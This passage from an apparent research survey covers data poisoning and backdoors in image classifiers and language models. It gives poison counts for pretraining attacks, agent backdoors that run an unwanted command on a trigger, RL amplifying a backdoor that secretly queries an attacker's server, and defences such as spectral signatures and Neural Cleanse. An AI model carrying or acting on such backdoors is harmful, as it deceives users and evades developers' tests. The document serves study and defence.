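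The attacker picks a random direction, places the poison $x_p$ at a distance r along it and labels it +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given example, so the genuine data have little effect on the weights in that direction. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any genuine example, ignoring its sign. Now suppose that training ended with $w \cdot x_p$ below 1. If the learner moved the weights slightly towards the poison, the poison's own loss would fall at a rate of $Cr^2$. The losses on genuine examples could rise at a rate of at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the penalty on large weights at a rate below 1. If

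$$Cr^2 > Cn\tau Rr + 1,$$

the move would lower the total loss, so training cannot have finished. The finished model must therefore have $w \cdot x_p \geq 1$.

The trigger is the same pattern at greater strength. If the model's outputs on ordinary inputs always lie between −B and B, adding $Bx_p$ to an input raises the model's output by at least B, which is enough to move the input to the attacker's class.

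With 1,000 training examples and τ = 0.1, the inequality requires the single poisoned example to be about 100 times as long as the longest genuine example, so a simple check would find it. In experiments on seven datasets, much shorter poisons worked, and on three of the datasets they were no longer than the longest genuine example.

The attack is easiest in a direction where the clean data have no component, such as the corner pixel that was dark in every clean digit in the BadNets experiment. In that case τ is effectively zero, and r only has to exceed $1/\sqrt{C}$. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same output on every clean input as a model trained without the poison.

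They later extended the proof to some neural networks, but under conditions that ordinary deep networks do not meet. The layers must be very wide, their weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the network must not add constants between layers. Without constants, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so an attacker can make the trigger so strong that the original input hardly matters. Pixel values have a limited range, which may rule out such a trigger in images. When the researchers trained a small network to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a single poisoned example of ordinary length worked, but the trigger was about four times as long as the longest genuine image.

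The proof applies even less directly to language models. An attacker can't make a token ten times as strong, and training that passes through the corpus once uses each document in only one step. Experiments are therefore needed to find how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise a language model.

### About 250 documents for every model size tested

The largest such experiment is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, and also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The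 corpora therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

The attack was meant to teach the model a harmless behavior, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

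The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the corpus at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though results varied somewhat between models. In Anthropic's published curves, perplexity after training with 250 poisoned documents rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the others. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models.

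A second experiment more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success at different poisoning rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. It was somewhat less effective when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data.

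Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same language switch through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. On the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

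The linear case suggests why clean data dilute the poison so little. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, training on more clean text hardly changes how the model responds to the trigger. This reasoning does not apply to subpopulation attacks, because a larger dataset also contains more correctly labelled members of the target group, which counteract the poison. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measured the amount of poison relative to the size of the group.

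### What a constant number changes

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here, and a larger corpus would require more, making the attack harder. If 250 documents are enough for a corpus of any size, growth instead makes the attack easier, because a larger crawl covers more sites where the attacker can publish, and the attacker doesn't have to write any more text. A developer who filters the data also has to find the same few documents among many more.

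Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. The number of documents needed was seldom an attacker's main problem, because getting any chosen page into the training data is harder. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The attacker also has to plant the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

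The study leaves open whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in models with more than 13 billion parameters, and whether about 250 would be enough to teach a behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training.

### An agent that runs an unwanted command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the agent experiment mentioned earlier, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous backdoor that ran an unwanted command on the user's computer whenever a trigger appeared. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison.

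Each model then went through clean post-training in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and terminal commands. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The last was reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters, which an attacker has to place in something the agent will read, such as a log or a chat message. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company might type such a path in a routine request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after deployment. The backdoor worked about as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned examples, so the models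 had learned the general pattern.

The table gives the success rates after the last stage, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | At least one hit in 32 attempts | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary string | Single attempt | 0.7 | 10.9 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | At least one hit in 32 attempts | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
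| Rare string | Single attempt | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The researchers gave the agent each request 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, so the headline figure of about 92% does not mean that the agent ran the command in 92% of attempts. They argue that this measure suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one to work. For a user making one request, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate of 50.9%, which is still alarming.

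With the rare string, the risk was concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk, 32 attempts would have produced at least one hit 44% of the time, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Results also varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the rate of at least one hit in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

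The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and models trained on clean data never produced it. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

In one version of the poison, the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. In another, ordinary prose stated the connection between the two as a fact. After post-training, the prose version had a 32-attempt rate of 92.7% on the largest model with the ordinary string, while the imitation conversations reached 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response but don't correct a false belief. The prose version is also harder to filter because it has no telltale chat formatting.

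This attack used far more poison than the gibberish experiment, with roughly 500,000 short documents at the 0.1% rate. When the researchers cut that to 2,500 documents, the 32-attempt rate for the rare string on the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The backdoor did not disappear, but the result does not support applying the 250-document figure to agents.

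### Two claims about scale

The gibberish study found that model size made little difference, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much easier to backdoor. These results are compatible because the gibberish study increased the amount of clean text with model size while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. In Hu and colleagues' agent study, all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the same amount of poison.

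A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, while a larger corpus may dilute the poison a little. These effects could have cancelled out in the gibberish study, but the agent study had no extra dilution to offset the effect of model size. The gibberish measure may also have hidden an effect of model size, since text that is already random can't become much worse.

The two studies also measured success at different stages. The gibberish figures come from pretraining, and the agent figures in the table come from the end of post-training. Immediately after pretraining, the 32-attempt rates for the ordinary string did not rise steadily with size; they were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from the smallest model to the largest. The steady rise appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when the models had learned the chat format. Size may therefore affect how well the backdoor carries over to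 a model's behavior as an agent, as well as how easily the model learns it.

Both experiments used models far smaller than current frontier models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models with at most 4 billion parameters. They also trained their smallest model on about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on about 25, and real developers might not vary the ratio this way.

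### Preference training can remove a backdoor or leave it intact

Later training can weaken a backdoor. The BadNets road-sign backdoor became much less effective when users retrained the network on Swedish signs, and some language-model backdoors are as fragile. In the study by Anthropic and its partners, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers were enough to reduce the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

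Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found the same weakness in a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They planted it during supervised fine-tuning of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. In a test that started from a lower poisoning rate of 0.5%, clean DPO reduced the success rate to near zero. So did clean PPO, an older method that trains a separate reward model on people's preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise its score.

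The agentic backdoor, by contrast, survived DPO almost unchanged. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate for the ordinary string fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The single-attempt rate fell from 48.7% to 48.3%, so allowing 32 attempts does not explain the difference between the two studies. The source of the preference data does not explain it either, because both studies took their pairs from the same public collection of conversations about harmful requests.

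The behaviour itself probably matters most. For a prompt x with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the model before this stage. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss depends only on the answers in the pairs. Training on pairs that favour refusing harmful requests directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests, but these pairs contain nothing about whether to run a command after seeing a file path.

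Earlier results fit this explanation. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2024 study of pretraining attacks found that a backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while one that made it give harmful answers mostly did not. But the two 2026 studies also differ in training stage and amount of poison. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with a few dozen examples during fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of documents during pretraining. No experiment has yet varied the behaviour, the stage and the amount of poison separately.

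A low success rate after clean preference training can also be falsely reassuring, because the backdoor came back when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the preference data as well. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate after DPO was 0% when they poisoned up to 4% of the refusals alone, 92.8% when they poisoned 1.5% of the preference pairs alone, and 100% when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs. They present splitting the poison between the two as a better use of a fixed budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal percentages need not mean equal numbers of examples.

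With PPO, they report that poisoning the preference data had little effect by itself, even at 5%, but revived the earlier backdoor in the larger models. They conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without erasing it. When a clean DPO stage came before PPO, however, poisoning the PPO data no longer revived the backdoor, so DPO seems to have suppressed it more thoroughly.

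### Reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor

Clean training can make a backdoor stronger if the planted behaviour helps the model score well. Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026). They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data so that the models would occasionally send a question to an attacker's server, which returned the correct answer. After fine-tuning, the models did this in 0% to 0.2% of responses.

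The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data with an unmodified reward. The method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The server's answers were usually correct, so the rare responses that used the server tended to score higher than the others. If 0.2% of responses use the server, a run with 64 responses per step produces about one every eight steps for training to reinforce.

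By the end, the models contacted the server in 40% to 98% of responses to training questions and in 13% to 30% of responses to two other question sets. In one Qwen run, the call rate rose from 2% to 97% while accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%. A developer tracking only accuracy would see a large improvement and miss the rise in server calls.

With a trigger, the attack was more selective and needed fewer poisoned examples. When the trigger was a common exam instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on about 73% of questions with the trigger and 7% of those without it. For Qwen, 40 to 45 poisoned examples were enough to plant the triggered behaviour, compared with about 3,000 for a version meant to act on every question.

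The attack requires the model to have internet access during reinforcement learning, and the attacker's server must stay online and give better answers than the model can. In these experiments, the server held the correct answers to every training and test question, taken from public datasets. The initial behaviour must also be strong enough. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a Qwen model with less poison in its fine-tuning data, 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

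Reinforcement learning had such a different effect in the agent study because the unwanted command did not help solve the terminal tasks that earned the reward, whereas in the experiments by Lai and colleagues the planted behaviour was the easiest way to earn one. The backdoor's success rate in the agent study stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The server can also pass on behaviour that earns no reward by itself. Lai and colleagues had the server add a product recommendation to its correct answers, with an instruction to copy the recommendation. Qwen copied it, and training reinforced the whole response. Qwen then mentioned the promoted brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about 3D printers, up from 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, so it did not develop the bias, but it still sent its questions to the server.

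A developer who tests a model only before reinforcement learning could easily miss such a backdoor. If the model contacts the server in 0.2% of its responses, a developer who tests 200 prompts has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it happen.

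## Defences that filter the training data or change the training

A developer who holds the training data can search it for poison, or train in a way that limits the poison's effect. The nearest-neighbour filter that stopped feature collisions relied on a network trained on clean data. The two best-known filters for backdoors instead use a network trained on the suspect data, and examine where it places each example in feature space.

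### Activation clustering

A backdoored network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but it does so because of different features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this difference to find the poison:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record each training example's activations in the last hidden layer.
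3. Take all the examples with one label and compress their activations to ten coordinates.
4. Split them into two clusters of nearby points.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison, then move on to the next label.

Step 4 always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so step 5 has to determine whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in a class with 15% poison the smaller cluster usually held about 15% of the examples. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images left out. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already had, and poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

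On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs or film reviews. It also worked when the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one varied class. All these attacks used an obvious trigger and wrong labels, and poisoned at least a tenth of the target class. The method assumes that poison is a minority of its class and that the network can distinguish it from the genuine members.

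### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry scored each example instead of assigning it to a cluster. The developer must supply ε, an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features $r_i$ of each example.
2. Within each class, subtract the class average $\bar{r}$.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred features as its rows.
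4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction: $\tau_i = ((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v)^2$.
5. Remove the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from every class and retrain from scratch.

Suppose that a class has six clean and two poisoned examples, each with two features:

| Examples | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (−2, 0) and (2, 0) | (−2, −2) and (2, −2) | 4 |
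| Clean | (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | (−1, −3) and (1, −3) | 9 |
| Poisoned | (−1, 8) and (1, 8) | (−1, 6) and (1, 6) | 36 |

The class average is (0, 2). After centring, the squares of the first coordinate add up to 14 and those of the second to 100. The products of the two coordinates add up to zero, so v points along the second axis and each score is the square of the second coordinate. With ε = 2, the method removes three examples: both poisons and one of the clean examples that score 9.

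The method fails if the poisons lie closer to the clean data, at (−1, 2) and (1, 2). The two sums are then 14 and 10, so v points along the first axis. The clean examples at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) now have the highest scores, and the poisons score no higher than the other clean examples.

In general, if poison makes up a share p of the class and its average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, it adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance in that direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the poison from the clean data if

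$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{p},$$

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, Δ has to be about 8 times σ, and with 1% about 24 times. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with less separation. It does show why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

The original tests used CIFAR-10, with small shapes or single pixels as triggers and 250 or 500 mislabelled images added to a class of 5,000. The 16 attacks in the main results had success rates between 74% and 99.9% before filtering. After filtering, the rates were within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 attacks. Most of the poisoned images it missed came from the weakest attacks. In the attack with the 74% success rate, it missed 57 of the 250 images, which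 was too few to plant the backdoor again.

### Where these filters fail, and a newer one

Both filters need the poison to stand out in feature space, and many later attacks avoid this. Saha and colleagues ran spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger poison and specified which class to search. The class held 100 poisons, but for most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the filter flagged was one of them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that even a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can leave poisoned and clean features hard to separate. Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many mislabelled images with patches, but say that classical filters struggle when the trigger differs from image to image.

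The strongest recent filter, *SCR* (2026), uses some trusted data. It reconstructs each training image's features from the features of clean reference images, then looks for classes where many of the reconstruction errors point in the same direction. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate. Across twelve dirty-label and clean-label attacks on three image datasets, it found more than 99.5% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean images. After retraining, average clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of what perfect filtering would give, although some classes lost more. SCR handles only backdoors with a single target label, and someone has to collect and check the reference images.

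*RPP* (2026) instead provides a mathematical guarantee for detecting poisoned examples. It is also designed for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others, whereas most earlier filters assume classes of similar size.

### Anti-backdoor learning

A developer can also leave the poison in the dataset and change the training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained networks on nine kinds of poisoned data and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the appearance of a real object, such as a bird. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, saw a high loss on mislabelled poison because their classifier was trained on clean data and had never learned the trigger.

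Filtering out low-loss examples early in training isn't enough, because some poison still has a high loss at that point and many clean examples soon have a low one. Li and colleagues therefore widened the gap and then trained against the backdoor:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, minimise $\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$ for each example, with γ = 0.5. Whenever an example's loss ℓ drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near this level, while poisoned ones tend to fall through it.
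2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining passes, minimise the average loss on the other examples minus the average loss on those set aside.

In step 3 the network unlearns the examples that were set aside. If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least nine tenths of the poison is still among the examples the network trains on normally. Unlearning a small sample can still work because all the poisoned examples share one trigger and one target label, so breaking the link between trigger and label for some examples weakens it for the rest.

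With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The table shows the success rates of four of these attacks as the poisoning rate increased. Without a defence, all four succeeded every time at poisoning rates of 10% and 50%.

| Trigger | Success at 10% poison | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
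| Pattern computed from a network | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blended pattern | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns are harder to unlearn because they resemble natural variation in the background. They also compared their first two steps with the older filters, using each method to pick out 1% of the data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures worked well on patches and computed patterns, but poorly on the four attacks whose triggers covered the whole image.

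According to the abstract, the resulting models perform as well as models trained on clean data, but their average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training on clean data. Random cropping and flipping of the training images may also account for part of the fall in attack success. The researchers used both when they tested defences but left them out when they measured the undefended attacks, because such changes weaken backdoors.

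The method would be less suitable for an attack that uses very little poison. *Narcissus* needed to poison only 25 of 50,000 training images, so at least 475 of the 500 images set aside would be clean. An attacker might also design poison that the network learns slowly, and two of the attacks in the study already slowed this learning somewhat.

A more recent method learns poisoned and clean examples in separate branches of the network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested it on an adaptive attack that made the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the attack success rate from 80.8% to 1.9%. The attack had used a special training loss to create this resemblance, which didn't transfer well to a network that the defender trained without that loss.

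### Filters against subpopulation attacks

All these methods look for something the poisoned examples share, such as a trigger. Subpopulation poison has no trigger. Jagielski and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on this kind of poison, along with TRIM and SEVER, two defences designed for availability attacks.

TRIM assumes that poison has a high loss:

1. Train a model on all n examples.
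2. Keep the n − m examples with the lowest loss, where m is the assumed number of poisons.
3. Retrain on those, compute the loss of all n examples again, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

SEVER uses a similar loop, but removes examples whose gradients pull the model unusually far in one direction. Jagielski and colleagues gave both defences the exact number of poisons, which a real developer would not know. The table shows the target damage, in percentage points, for four groups of faces, each attacked with twice as many poisons as the group had genuine members.

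| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM cut the average damage from 33 to about 12 points, but it slightly increased the damage to one group. It helped little or not at all on film reviews.

An artificial example in the study shows how TRIM can make things worse. The data had three groups of 20 points, and the attacker added 30 mislabelled points to one group. The wrong labels outnumbered the right ones, so the model learned the wrong label for that group. The group's genuine points then had high loss, so TRIM discarded them and kept the poison.

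The backdoor filters did no better. Jagielski and colleagues tried each on the worst-hit group in two datasets:

| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
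| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering removed all the poisoned faces, but it also discarded a quarter of the training set because the poison shared a cluster with many ordinary faces. Losing that data raised the error on other faces by 3.8 points. On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data but only 13.3% of the poison, about as much as removing reviews at random would have.

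The poisoned faces and reviews are ordinary apart from their labels, so they have no strong shared feature that distinguishes them from the rest of their class. There are also few of them. About 40 poisoned faces in a class of roughly 3,500 make up just over 1% of it, and at that share the proof for spectral signatures requires a very large separation between poisoned and clean examples.

### Voting among separately trained models

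A defence that doesn't try to recognise poison avoids this problem. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited how many models any one poisoned example can reach:

1. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Classify a new input by a vote of the k models. If there is a tie, choose the class with the lower number.

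The part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself, so that adding poison cannot move other examples to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random choices. Inserting or deleting one example then changes one part and therefore at most one model.

Suppose that 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "stop" over "speed limit". In the worst case, each change to the training set moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit" and narrows the lead by two. After 14 changes the vote is 26 to 24, and "stop" still wins. After 15 it is 25 to 25, and "stop" wins only if it has the lower class number. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner c, the guaranteed number of harmless changes is

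$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}(n_{c'} + [c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. A guarantee of 14 therefore covers seven altered examples.

The calculation uses the number of poisons but not their appearance, labels or purpose, so it covers targeted and subpopulation attacks as long as the vote on each input in question has a wide enough margin. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. If 50 clean models would vote 40 to 10 for "stop" on a sign with a sticker, 14 poisons cannot change the outcome for that sign.

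The defence lowers accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. In the table, the median guarantee is the number of insertions or deletions for which the vote provably stays correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
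| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models trained on about 1,000 images, and their vote was right 70.2% of the time. A single network with a different architecture, which Tran and colleagues trained on all 50,000 clean images, scored 92.7%. Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is k/2 for k models, but beyond some point the models become so inaccurate that their votes spread across classes and the margins shrink.

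Most published attacks also make many more than nine changes to the training data. With 50 models, the guarantee can never cover more than 25 changes, and the subpopulation attack on CIFAR-10 used 126 poisons. Small groups may be especially exposed. If a group has 126 training images, each of the 50 models gets only two or three of them, so the votes on the group's members are likely to be close.

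Levine and Feizi got much better results for the case where the attacker can only change labels. They trained one shared feature extractor on all the images without their labels, and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee for the median test image covered 392 flipped labels. This version would not protect against an attacker who adds new images.

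*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better base models are the main way to improve guarantees. If the conjecture is true, training models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the models use the learning method that needs the least data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained somewhat stronger guarantees by using each example in several models. The original calculation counts a model as compromised if its training data contain even one poisoned example. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead analyses the models' internals, but only for poisoned labels.

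In practice, voting can protect against far more poison than the guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make a language model with about one billion parameters bring up a chosen subject. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, depending on the subject and on how randomly the model chose its words. Against 20 models that voted on each token, it succeeded at most 3% of the time.

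## Defences that inspect or repair a trained image model

A user who downloads a network or pays a company to train one usually never sees the poisoned training data, so they cannot filter it. The user has the network's parameters and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, too few to train a replacement. Finding another network can be hard if the task is unusual. The user can check the network for a backdoor, try to repair it, or screen its inputs while it is in use.

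### Searching for a trigger with Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors by reconstructing their triggers. Making a clean network classify every kind of road sign as a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the images. If the network has a backdoor that does this, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on all images should be no larger than the trigger.

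The search uses a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ of pixel colours. Together they turn an image x into

$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta.$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays the same. For each label t, the user solves

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \sum_{x} \ell(f(x'), t) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

over the clean images. The first term pushes the altered images towards label t, and the second keeps the mask small. The search adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the images end up with label t. The size of the mask is the sum of its values, or roughly the number of pixels it covers.

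The user then looks for a label with an abnormally small mask:

1. Find the median mask size over all labels.
2. Calculate each mask's distance from that median.
3. Take the median of these distances and multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. Divide each distance by the result to get the label's anomaly index.
5. Flag every label that has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

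Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 14, 62, 70, 74, 78, 82, 85, 90, 96 and 115. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 66, 18, 10, 6, 2, 2, 5, 10, 16 and 35. The median distance is 10, which becomes 14.8 after scaling. The label with the smallest mask has an index of 66/14.8, or about 4.5, so the user flags it. The label with the largest mask has an index of 2.4, but a large mask doesn't indicate a backdoor.

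Wang and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored networks. They made four by BadNets-style poisoning, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two came from an attack that designs a trigger to activate particular neurons strongly and then retrains an existing network. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The method also flagged 23 harmless labels in a face recognition network with 1,283 labels, and one harmless label in another network.

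For the BadNets-style attacks, the reconstructed triggers were in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. For the other two networks, the search found different patterns elsewhere in the picture, with masks only 9% and 16% as large as the real triggers. A user of such a network would learn that it has a backdoor, but not which sticker or symbol triggers it.

### Where the search fails

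A large trigger needs a large mask, which may not stand out. On German traffic signs, the method failed when the white square was larger than 14×14 pixels, or about 19% of the picture. Searching for larger triggers causes false alarms, because natural features can work as triggers too. Liu and colleagues' EX-RAY paper reports that another scanner could wrongly flag over 400 of 552 clean networks when it allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels.

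The method can also miss backdoors when one network has several. If three more labels in the example had backdoors, with masks of 15, 16 and 17 instead of 62, 70 and 74, the median distance would rise from 10 to 25.5. The highest index among the four backdoored labels would then be 1.7, and the user would flag none of them. In the experiments, the method worked with at most three backdoored labels out of ten on handwritten digits and eight out of 43 on traffic signs. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly when there were more, so a cautious user could repair every label without deciding which were suspicious.

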